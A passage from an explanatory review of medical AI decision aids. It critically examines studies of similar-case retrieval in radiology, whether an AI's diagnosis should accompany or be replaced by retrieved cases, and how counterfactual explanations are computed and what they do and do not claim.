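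Beside the similar images, the Siemens tool shows reference text from the medical publisher Thieme. The text covers each disease's typical signs, the conditions that resemble it and common pitfalls. Röhrich's tool offered lists of possible diagnoses with links to Radiopaedia. The benefit in these studies may come partly or mostly from finding the right reference page quickly, and none of them tested the similar cases without the text. A trial could isolate the effect of the images by giving one group the full tool and another the same reference pages with a keyword search.

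Two studies of the same Siemens tool show that readers' accuracy depends on much more than the tool. Both used 50 scans and counted a case as correct if any of three answers was right, yet residents with the tool reached 93% accuracy in Pogarell's study and 34% in Haubold's. Pogarell's residents had at least three years of experience, while Haubold's were mostly in their first or second year. Pogarell's readers also received a short history with symptoms and smoking status, and could filter the results by such features, while Haubold's knew only the patient's age and sex. Pogarell and colleagues also chose diseases that the tool covered and representative scans of them, which made good matches more likely.

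Choe's design also favoured retrieval because the 80 test cases came from the tool's own collection of 288 patients, all of whom had one of four diseases. The test scans therefore came from the same source as the stored cases, and a reader who noticed that the results showed only four diseases could rule out many wrong answers. The orbital study used newer patients than those in its store, although the store included cases of each of their diseases.

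In every study except the orbital one, readers worked without retrieval first, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Haubold and colleagues tried to address this with extra rounds. A year later, three residents read the scans again without the tool, and then once more with it on the same day. Their scores did not rise significantly without the tool but rose again with it, so practice is less likely to explain the whole gain. But by the last round, the residents had already read the same scans once that day.

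The round a year later could also have shown whether readers learn from using retrieval. In commentary on Choe's study, reported by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the radiologist Mark Wielpütz described retrieval as a shortcut in learning the patterns of diseases. If he is right, readers should keep some of their gain after the tool is gone. The lack of a significant rise is compatible with both that and a return to their original scores.

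### Was time saved, or moved?

Spada and colleagues list lower workload as a potential benefit of retrieval because it replaces manual searches. The 2025 lung study is the only one that timed reading and searching separately. When the residents reread the first set with mandatory retrieval, their median time on the scan itself fell by 50 seconds and their median search time rose by 50 seconds, which suggests that time moved from reading to searching. The total fell from 166 to 145 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.356).

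Retrieval may explain little of even the faster reading, because reading also became faster in the second set, where the tool was optional both times. Total time fell by 56.5 seconds in that set, more than twice as much as in the set that compared no tool with mandatory use. The residents were seeing those scans for the second time, knew the software better and opened it slightly less often. Böttcher and colleagues attribute the trend to growing experience with the tool, which may have contributed. In a before-and-after study without this second set, researchers could have attributed all the time saved by practice to retrieval.

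This is a serious problem for Röhrich's 31%. All the readings without the tool came first, and the second phase followed 9 to 15 months later because of the pandemic. By then the residents had reported many more chest CTs. The mean time also fell, from 186 to 115 seconds, in readings where the radiologists looked nothing up. The tool can't have directly shortened those readings, though they may have been easier cases.

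The percentage comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. The tool made look-ups more common, and readings with look-ups take longer, so the adjustment may leave out time that the tool itself added. Without the adjustment, mean reading time fell from 279 to 222 seconds, or about 20%, and some of that may be due to practice. Röhrich and colleagues note that experience gained between the phases could have biased the result, but argue against this because the trained radiologists, who gained relatively little experience in those months, improved as much as the residents. That comparison does not rule out the effects of familiarity with the study's procedure or a wish to finish, which the paper also mentions.

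Haubold's residents became slower, but the slowdown shrank as they learned the software. Retrieval added 77 seconds per case in the first 25 cases and 13 seconds in the last 25. The effect varied widely between residents. One went from 131 to 325 seconds per case and gained one correct diagnosis, while another became slightly faster and went from 9 correct diagnoses to 23. Because the first round allowed no searching, the study also compares searching with not searching. In ordinary work, a puzzled resident would have spent time on a book or a website.

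The orbital study, where total time hardly changed, gives the best estimate for a department whose radiologists already look things up. Each radiologist there had only four cases to get used to the tool, so experienced users might do better. A hospital could reasonably hope for more accurate diagnoses in the same time, but it has no good reason yet to plan for fewer radiologist hours.

### Who gains, and on which patients

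The main evidence that retrieval helps beginners comes from Pogarell's students, who gained more than the residents and ended close to them. But the residents finished at 93%, so they had little room to gain as much. Choe's results show no such difference in gains. For scans with a definite pattern of usual interstitial pneumonia, a common form of lung scarring, Diagnostic Imaging reports gains from 52% to 72% among physicians outside radiology and from 67% to 85% among residents. In Röhrich's study, accuracy barely rose for residents (48.1% to 48.6%) or trained radiologists (41.7% to 44.9%).

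The orbital study splits its results by experience in two ways. Both compare readings that used only the usual references with readings that used only retrieval.

| Group | Usual references only | Retrieval only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of orbital MRI | 52.0% | 77.3% | 0.10 |
| Little experience | 57.4% | 69.8% | 0.15 |
| Sufficient experience | 56.3% | 66.7% | 0.79 |
| Residents | 62.3% | 79.5% | 0.09 |
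| Board-certified radiologists | 59.1% | 53.1% | 0.62 |
| Senior radiologists | 40.7% | 77.4% | 0.01 |

Rumberger and colleagues point out that radiologists who had never read an orbital MRI seem to gain the most, but none of the three differences by experience is statistically significant. By job title, only seniors clearly gain. The two patterns are compatible, since a senior radiologist can be a beginner with a rare disease. But the groups are small (11 of 27 correct against 24 of 31 for the seniors), and the sorting of easy cases distorts this comparison. The figures are weak evidence for restricting the tool to trainees or promising it to consultants.

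Few studies have tested similar cases with true specialists. In Böttcher's study, the expert, who had over ten years of experience in chest CT, judged the retrieved results relevant in 27 of 28 cases, while the residents did so in about half. But the expert never read the scans without the tool, so the study cannot show whether it improved the expert's diagnoses.

Nearly all the test cases were rare or difficult, and often both. The gains therefore should not be assumed to hold for a routine list of common findings, where radiologists already do well and a search would mostly add time. In the orbital study, retrieval seemed to help most with cases that readers called easy (65.5% to 91.2%) and less with those they called hard (56.6% to 62.0%). But the radiologists rated difficulty after each reading, so a close match on the screen may have made a hard case feel easy.

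Retrieval can also mislead readers. In the orbital study, average accuracy rose for 21 cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9. In three of those nine cases, two of three radiologists were right without the tool and none of three were right with it. With so few readers per case, some reversals will occur by chance, and Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether misleading matches caused these. They also found no clear relationship between how well the tool retrieved a disease and how accurately the radiologists diagnosed it, so better retrieval may not improve diagnosis. None of the radiology studies reports how often readers abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing poor matches.

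That measure would be useful because, in the pathology study, every pathologist became more confident on both tasks, including the one whose accuracy fell on one task.

### Who built the tools

Siemens Healthineers developed its tool with the hospital that ran Haubold's study, and employees of Siemens and Thieme co-wrote the paper. A Siemens employee also co-wrote Pogarell's study. Böttcher and colleagues tested the same product but list only university and hospital affiliations. Röhrich's team used a research prototype from contextflow, a Viennese company listed among the paper's affiliations. Coreline Soft states in *Deep learning based ILD diagnosis by chest CT* that Choe's system used the company's lung texture algorithm.

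The researchers who tested the orbital tool also developed it. The Digital Health Accelerator of the Berlin Institute of Health, a public programme, funded four of them, and five could benefit if the software is licensed commercially.

These interests have no simple relationship to the results, since the smallest gain in accuracy comes from a study that involved a company. Choices in reporting are easier to see. Röhrich's abstract gives accuracy only for readings with a look-up, Böttcher's compares different patients, and the orbital study's main analysis groups readings by a choice that the tool influenced. In all three studies, the benefit is smaller when the same or equivalent cases are compared with and without access to the tool. Evidence would be much stronger from a team that has no stake in the tool and names that comparison as its main result before the study starts.

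### From diagnosis to treatment

All seven studies tested diagnosis from images, and their results do not carry over to retrieving similar patients from health records to guide treatment. A stored scan can have a confirmed diagnosis, but a stored treatment record shows only what happened after one treatment, not what would have happened after another. For example, the ten most similar patients may have done well on a drug because doctors gave it to patients who were less ill in ways that the search did not capture.

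A reader study of such a tool would also be harder to score, because there is often no equivalent of a tissue sample to show which treatment was best. Researchers could ask specialists to judge the decisions, or randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the tool and compare how their patients fare.

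## Should similar cases accompany the AI's answer or replace it?

The retrieval tools that radiologists have tested did not give a diagnosis, but many hospital AI systems do. Developers who add similar cases to such a system must decide whether to keep showing its answer. The cases can justify an answer the clinician has already seen, or serve as the evidence from which she draws her own conclusion.

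The choice also affects which cases the clinician sees. In the earlier example, the AI classifies a 61-year-old's lung nodule as malignant. Of the four stored cases, A (a scar) is the closest match, followed by B and C (both cancers) and then D (a benign growth).

| Display | AI's answer | Cases on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the answer | "Malignant" | B and C |
| Answer with the nearest cases of any diagnosis | "Malignant" | A, B and C |
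| Nearest cases only | None | A, B and C |
| Cases for and against the clinician's own first judgement | None | B, C and A if she said "malignant"; A, D and B if she said "benign" |

### The arguments for showing and withholding

The AI's answer saves effort, since the clinician can check one diagnosis instead of weighing several. It also reflects what the model has learned from thousands of patients. A few similar cases may convey less, as Tschandl and colleagues' results with only two retrieved images suggest.

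Similar cases shown beside the AI's answer can help a clinician check it, provided that the cases can support a different answer. The European Society of Radiology's *Can training data help radiologists to open deep learning black box?* describes a proposal to show the training cases nearest to the patient, with their true labels and the model's predicted labels. The display could also include the density of training cases around the patient. A radiologist could then notice that the model had misclassified similar patients, or that it had been trained on very few of them.

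The main argument for withholding the AI's answer is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A clinician who reads "malignant" before studying the nodule may look mainly for signs of cancer. Similar cases could make this worse. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. *Cases Are King*, a user study of explanation by example, reports that the similarity of the case affects how convincing people find the explanation. A wrong answer shown with two similar-looking cancers may therefore be harder to reject than the same answer alone.

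Another remedy for anchoring is to ask for the clinician's decision before revealing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied this timing with X-rays of dogs. But Cabitza and Campagner report higher diagnostic accuracy when the AI's answer came first, so early advice is not always harmful.

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) also suggest that ready answers could, in the long run, erode clinicians' skills and encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors defer to the machine to avoid accusations of malpractice. They acknowledge that the loss of skill still needs strong empirical confirmation, but argue that designers should assume the risk is real until someone shows otherwise.

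The AI still influences clinicians when its answer is hidden. If every similar case on the screen is a cancer, most clinicians will guess the AI's answer.

### Four confirmed examples beside the answer

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested cases as support for an AI's answer. Their display showed a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis and four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The two factors are that the AI retrieves correct images and that the clinician judges them to match the patient.

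So the display gave the AI's answer but, like the restricted retrieval described earlier, showed no examples of a competing diagnosis. Solomon and colleagues leave the intelligent selection of similar images to future research, which suggests that the examples matched the AI's label and not the individual patient.

The participants were 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists and the rest from internal medicine, anaesthesiology, surgery and emergency medicine. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays online, choosing from 14 options. They diagnosed three X-rays without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and the four examples. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right in two-thirds of cases. The last column below combines the two published figures in that proportion.

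| Display | Doctors correct when the AI was right | Doctors correct when the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70% with examples, but that figure covers only cases where the AI was right. Over all cases, the AI's diagnosis adds about 14 percentage points to accuracy, and the examples add about three more. Even where the AI was right, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (57% to 81% with examples, 51% to 76% with the diagnosis alone), so the examples may have added nothing.

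The examples also did not help doctors reject wrong diagnoses. Doctors were similarly accurate with and without AI on the cases it got wrong, which Solomon and colleagues take as a sign that doctors fall back on their own expertise in those cases. But the doctors got only 24% of those cases right without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the examples increase over-reliance.

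When the doctors had little confidence in a diagnosis, they were right roughly 30% of the time with the examples, 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with the heatmap. However, they rated their confidence after seeing the display. The display may have influenced which cases they felt unsure about, so the low-confidence cases in one condition may have been easier than those in another. A better test would ask for a confidence rating first and then randomly decide whether the doctor sees the examples.

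When the AI was right, radiologists were 65% accurate with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heatmap. The 25 radiologists each answered three questions per display, so the five-point difference between examples and the diagnosis alone is only a few answers. The study did not measure time.

### When the model itself reasons from examples

Solomon's AI reached its diagnosis without using the four examples. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that depends on its examples. The model estimates gestational age, the number of weeks since the start of a pregnancy, from an ultrasound image of the fetal head.

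The model stores parts of its training images as prototypes. To estimate age, it measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes, weights the similarities and selects one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. It explains its answer as "this looks like that", with a heatmap marking the matching regions. Nicolson and colleagues removed weak connections from the model so that the four prototypes on the screen accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. Cases retrieved to accompany an ordinary classifier's answer may not show how it reached that answer, because it may have relied on other features.

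Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated the age in 65 images at each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its prototypes.

| Stage | Mean error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 days |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days |

The improvement with the estimate was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the further improvement with the prototypes was not (p = 0.6). The paper lists each of the ten participants' changes between the last two stages. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those changes puts the average effect of adding prototypes between about 4.5 days better and 1.7 days worse. Everyone saw the prototypes last, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

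Six participants improved with the prototypes and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The participant who improved most gave estimates within the model's range 49% of the time before the prototypes and 98% of the time with them. Another participant's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

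These changes make sense because the model alone had a mean error of only 9.4 days. Most participants could improve by following it, so an explanation could help by persuading participants to do so, even if it did not reveal which estimates were wrong. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a participant moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards a worse one. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without prototypes and 69.2% with them, a difference that was not significant.

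Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and change in error). But nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. A department therefore could not tell in advance which clinicians the display would help, but it could try the display with each of them and measure the results.

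Confidence rose slightly with the prototypes, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust in the model did not rise. One participant complained that the marked regions often had no visible relationship to the test image.

The prototypes added little time. Participants took 19.6 seconds per image with them and 17.2 seconds without, a difference that was also not significant. But the task was unusual, as sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetus and had no training in judging it by eye. They may have been readier to accept the AI's help than in their usual work. The experiment also had no stage that showed prototypes without the AI's estimate, so it does not show what would happen if prototypes replaced the estimate.

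### Cases without a recommendation

Earlier research on case retrieval in pathology focused on the search itself. In 2019, Cai and colleagues developed a tool that let pathologists refine what counted as similar when they searched for images. Cabitza and colleagues cite it as a precursor to their own research on whether similar cases can replace the AI's answer. User control matters more when cases replace the answer, because a poor definition of similarity can mislead the clinician and there is no separate prediction to contradict it. But a clinician who can adjust the search could keep adjusting it until the results support her first guess.

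Cabitza and colleagues' "pro-hoc" explanation replaces the AI's advice with cases for each possible diagnosis, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which justifies advice already given. They tested it with 16 orthopaedic doctors (ten spine specialists and six residents), who looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays.

Each doctor first decided whether there was a fracture. The system then showed the two most similar cases with the same diagnosis as the doctor's and the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis. A doctor who said "fracture", for example, saw two fractures and one intact spine. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis.

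This arrangement prevents the diagnoses on the screen from revealing the AI's answer. Their proportions depend only on the doctor's first answer, so she has to compare the images to learn anything. But two of the three cases always match her diagnosis, even when she is wrong, which may reinforce her mistake.

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% over 288 decisions (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 answers, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. A test that pairs each doctor's first and final answers suits these data better, but its result is also not significant (p = 0.21, assuming the decisions are independent).

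Six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the residents did, yet the residents rated the cases as more useful. The specialists had more room to improve because they started at 76% accuracy and the residents at 83%. The paper states that the system helped avoid a potential mistake in every six aided diagnoses, based on the specialists' effect size. That would mean about 30 fewer errors in the specialists' 180 decisions, which is impossible because all the doctors together changed only 16 answers. Across all the doctors, errors fell by six in 288 decisions, or one in 48.

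When the doctors' confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Cabitza and colleagues see this as a possible sign of a good user experience. The pattern could also come from showing doctors more cases that agree with them than disagree.

Some retrieved cases were misleading. One patient had a fracture that is hard to see on an X-ray, and the most similar cases had no fracture. Another patient had no fracture, but the closest match did. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious than a false alarm, which further imaging would normally correct, so they recommend designing such tools to favour sensitivity.

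### Designs that slow the clinician down

Pro-hoc explanation is one of several designs that Cabitza and colleagues call "frictional AI". These designs make decisions take more effort so that the clinician thinks before accepting advice. For example, a system can give several candidate answers, decline to answer a difficult case, impose a delay or wait for the clinician's own opinion.

A "judicial" design presents arguments for opposing diagnoses and leaves the decision to the clinician. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested one with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists on 18 difficult X-rays. The participants first looked for fractures on their own. They then saw two heatmaps, one marking the regions that supported a fracture and the other marking the regions that supported its absence.

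Experienced participants became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and the paper reports that accuracy rose by 0.24 overall. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing two explanations was too difficult for them. The result is encouraging for specialists, but the study was small and exploratory, and it tested heatmaps rather than similar cases. A second look at each X-ray may also explain some of the gain.

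*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an ongoing experiment that compares the judicial design with ordinary AI advice. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten written cases. For the first five, an AI system recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the other five, participants see arguments for two diagnoses, either from one system or from two systems that disagree. The researchers measure accuracy and how much participants feel that the decision is their own. In a related research proposal, *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi (2025) expects the single recommendation to produce higher accuracy because it is less ambiguous and requires less effort. The judicial design would then be worthwhile only if it preserved clinicians' skills and sense of responsibility.

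Two features of the experiment will make its results hard to interpret. All participants receive the single recommendations first, so practice may improve their performance with the judicial design, as the researchers acknowledge. One of the two diagnoses in the judicial cases is also always correct, whereas a real system could present persuasive arguments for two wrong ones.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without AI or with one of three kinds of text from a large language model: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Physicians who received the list diagnosed less accurately than those who received one answer with its reasoning. This suggests that offering more alternatives can weaken good advice,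 although a list of diagnoses differs from a pair of opposing arguments or a set of similar cases.

### When to withhold the answer

None of these experiments compared similar cases alone with the same cases plus the AI's answer. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see neither, the answer, the cases, or both, and would include enough AI errors to measure over-reliance. Until someone runs that test, the best guide to whether to show the answer is how accurate the AI is compared with the clinicians who would use it.

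Suppose that readers who see the AI's answer with supporting cases are right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, like the readers with the persuasive aid in the earlier example. Suppose also that they would be right 80% of the time with cases alone. The two displays then give equal accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time. Showing the answer leads to more correct diagnoses than cases alone if the AI is more accurate than that, and fewer if it is less accurate.

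The AI's estimate of gestational age was so much better than clinicians' unaided judgement that hiding it would probably do harm. The practical argument for leaving out the AI's answer is strongest for rare diseases that have no reliable classifier. Clinicians then lose nothing by seeing only similar cases, and the orbital study found that retrieval without an AI diagnosis made radiologists more accurate. When specialists and the AI are about equally good at a task, the fracture studies give a reason to test withholding the AI's answer from specialists, but not yet to adopt it.

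It is also uncertain how much time clinicians would need if similar cases replaced the answer. The gestational age study measured time with prototypes shown beside an answer, so clinicians could glance at the prototypes or ignore them. Without an answer they would have to study the cases, which could take more than a minute per scan, as mandatory searches typically did in Böttcher and colleagues' study. That delay may be acceptable for a puzzling scan but not for a long list of routine ones. Doctors in the pro-hoc study found the cases more useful when they judged the X-ray more complex, which also favours reserving cases for difficult images.

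Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming an accuracy gain as small as theirs would take about 6,000 decisions, roughly 20 times as many as they collected. For specialists, 320 decisions might be enough to confirm the effect if it is as large as it looked.

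## How is a counterfactual explanation made, and what does it claim?

Unlike a similar case, which is a real patient, a counterfactual explanation describes a hypothetical one. Software creates this patient by altering the input until the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model's internal calculations, which may involve millions of numbers.

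### Finding the closest change

The software looks for the altered input *x*′ that solves this problem:

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the patient's real data, *x*′ is the altered data and *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data. The target output is *y*′, for example a risk of 50%, so the squared term is zero when the model's output equals the target. The distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much a missed target counts compared with distance, and "arg min" means the solution is the *x*′ with the smallest total. In practice, the software keeps the model fixed and solves for *x*′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

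Suppose that a model estimates the risk of a disease from age and body mass index (BMI):

log-odds = −8 + 0.05 × age + 0.15 × BMI

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 correspond to a risk of 50%, and higher log-odds to a higher risk. A man aged 60 with a BMI of 36 has log-odds of −8 + 3 + 5.4 = 0.4, or a risk of about 60%. To bring the estimate down to 50%, the software has to lower the log-odds by 0.4. It can do this by lowering either his BMI by about 2.7 points (0.4 / 0.15), to 33.3, or his age by 8 years (0.4 / 0.05), to 52.

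The role of λ is easiest to see if the software may change only BMI and measures distance in BMI points. At λ = 100, the best solution is to leave the patient as he is, because missing the target by almost 10 percentage points adds only about 1 to the total, while reaching it would add 2.7. At λ = 1,000, the solution is a BMI of about 33.7 and a risk of 51%, and higher values of λ bring the BMI closer to 33.3.

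### Many answers for one patient

A model can have infinitely many counterfactuals for the same person, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out, so developers need a cost function to rank them. In the example, a 56-year-old with a BMI of 34.6 would also fall just below 50%. Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how the software measures distance.

| Distance measure | Closest patient with a 50% risk |
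|---|---|
| Changes in years and BMI points, added together | Age 60, BMI 33.3 |
| Squared changes, added together | Age 59.2, BMI 33.6 |
| Changes divided by each measurement's typical spread (here 12 years and 3 BMI points), then added | Age 52, BMI 36 |

Squaring favours small changes to every measurement, which makes the explanation harder to read. Wachter and colleagues suggest the last measure as a sensible default, because it tends to change few measurements and allows for their different scales. They calculate spread as the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the dataset's median. But this makes the explanation depend on other patients. If the typical spread were 10 years and 5 BMI points, the closest counterfactual would again be a BMI of 33.3, even though neither the model nor the patient had changed.

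An unrestricted search can also describe people who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1 but kept a plain squared distance, some counterfactual students had earlier grade averages of −1.6 or 8.4. With the spread-adjusted distance, the earlier grades did not change. A medical model that codes sex or smoking status as 0 or 1 would need the same restriction.

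Developers can also keep each measurement within the range of the training data. Wachter and colleagues did so for a model that estimated diabetes risk from eight measurements, including age, BMI and number of pregnancies. With a target score of 0.5, one woman's explanation was that she would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose drink had been 154.3. But a value within that range can still be implausible in combination with the others, so the researchers suggest changing related variables together.

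The man in the example cannot become 52 again, so developers might fix his age and let only his BMI change. That makes sense if he wants to know what he could do differently. But a clinician deciding whether to believe the model may still want to know that eight years of age affect its output as much as 2.7 BMI points. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) makes a similar distinction between explanations for contesting a decision and recommendations for obtaining a better one. An explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect the factors that actually produced the model's output, including those that nobody can change.

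Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one leaves a lot out. The patient's age adds 3 to the log-odds, and the estimate would be far below 50% without it. But if the clinician sees only "BMI 33.3", she might conclude that age played no part in the estimate.

### A fact about the model, not a forecast for the patient

The statement "At a BMI of 33.3, the model would have estimated a 50% risk" describes the model, and anyone with access to the software can check it by entering the new value. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls counterfactual explanations "always truthful" about the model because they use its actual predictions. But the calculation gives no evidence for the causal claim that this man's risk would fall to 50% if he reduced his BMI to 33.3, even if the model's original estimate of 60% was correct.

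The model's figure of 0.15 per BMI point comes from comparing different people. Heavier people may also exercise less, or take medicines that raise both their weight and their risk. Suppose BMI itself causes only a third of the difference, or 0.05 per point. Losing 2.7 points would then lower the man's log-odds from 0.4 to about 0.27 and his risk from 60% to 57%. The model's estimate would still fall to 50%, because its only inputs are his age and BMI. If he lost the weight because of an undiagnosed illness, his risk might rise while the estimate fell.

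König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may have fewer symptoms and receive a different prediction, but is still just as infected. The researchers propose recommending only actions that are likely to change the person's real condition. This requires knowing at least which variables directly affect which others, and for many diseases doctors know only some of these causal links.

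Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and treats the variables as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and unnecessary for many purposes, although they might help medical professionals choose a treatment. Finding errors in the data, for example, doesn't require one. Suppose the man weighs 98 kilograms and a nurse recorded his height as 165 centimetres instead of 172. His real BMI is 33.1, so correcting the record lowers the estimate to just below 50%. The counterfactual shows the clinician that an error of this size would matter, and she can check for one by measuring his height again.

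Chou, Moreira and colleagues' systematic review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), concludes that the main counterfactual algorithms have no causal basis and can present spurious correlations as explanations. This is a serious objection to using counterfactuals to choose a treatment, but a weaker objection to using them to inspect a model. For example, the review mentions deep learning models that learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on X-rays. If removing the token from the image changed the diagnosis, the counterfactual would expose a spurious correlation that the hospital needs to know about.

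People do confuse the two kinds of claim. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments in which a total of 364 laypeople considered how a man called Tom could raise his salary. Some participants learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactuals, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Those who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes as a way to earn more. They did not rate the features as more predictive of salary than the other group did, so the counterfactuals seem to have affected specifically their beliefs about causes.

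The effect was fairly small in the first experiment, and the counterfactuals did not significantly change recommendations about education and employment sector, which participants already saw as causes of higher pay. Clinicians already believe that obesity contributes to many diseases, so with a familiar risk factor like this they may be more likely to misjudge the size of its effect than to invent a new cause. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as large an effect in unfamiliar domains, which for a clinician could mean a new blood marker. In their second experiment, a note that the correlations AI systems learn are not necessarily causal brought recommendations down to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

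### Redrawing a scan

The smallest change to a scan that alters the model's answer is usually useless as an explanation. Tiny changes to many pixels can make a classifier give a completely different answer while the image looks the same to a person. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues regard them as counterfactuals. The altered image seems to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so software that generates counterfactuals must also keep the image realistic.

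Developers therefore use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training data. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into an image. They applied it to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina.

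The software first adds noise to the patient's retinal photograph, but stops before the image is completely destroyed. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the classifier steers the image towards the target diagnosis, and a penalty on distance from the original photograph limits the changes. If the target is disease, small haemorrhages and other lesions appear, while the main blood vessels and the optic disc stay largely the same. If the target is a healthy eye, the lesions disappear. The process took a little over a minute per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

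The strength of the penalty affects how much of the photograph stays the same. At a strength of 0.7, the classifier still classified 27% of the diseased photographs as diseased after the software had edited them to look healthy. At 0.3, the figure was 6%. At 0.2, the software generally removed the lesions completely but also altered the blood vessels heavily. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5, at which 14% were still classified as diseased.

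When an ordinary classifier steered the process, the added lesions were often barely visible. A classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations produced clear lesions but diagnosed less accurately (a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier, averaged over healthy and diseased eyes). The final method combines guidance from both. This makes the pictures clearer, but they only partly reflect the more accurate classifier, whose diagnoses a clinician would presumably see.

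### What the retinal test proves

Ilanchezian and colleagues first tested whether the images looked real. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three photographs and tried to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of the images from an older method without a diffusion model.

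In a separate test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or as showing retinopathy serious enough for a referral. Half of the generated photographs showed healthy eyes with disease added, and half showed diseased eyes with the disease removed. The ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly (p = 0.6). For a generated photograph, "correct" meant the diagnosis it was made to show.

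This is good evidence that the software can add and remove signs that ophthalmologists recognise as disease. If the changes had been too subtle to notice, the ophthalmologists would have graded each generated image by its original condition and usually been wrong.

The result does not prove that generated images are as easy to grade as real ones. The odds of a correct grade were 0.83 times as high for generated images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.65. Participants graded 81% of real images correctly, so the interval corresponds to between about 64% and 88% for generated ones. Ilanchezian and colleagues also selected only generated images that more than five participants had taken for real in the earlier test. Typical images from the software might be graded correctly less often. However, the real images included a few severe cases, which are easier to grade, and this favoured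 the real images.

The test also does not show that the classifier relied on the lesions in the picture. The diffusion model has learned from thousands of photographs what a diseased retina looks like, so it could draw a typical haemorrhage from only vague guidance by the classifier. The study did not compare the images with later photographs of the same patients, so a generated image is not a forecast of how a patient's eye will look if the disease develops. It also did not measure whether the images help ophthalmologists decide when to trust the classifier, or whether they improve diagnosis.

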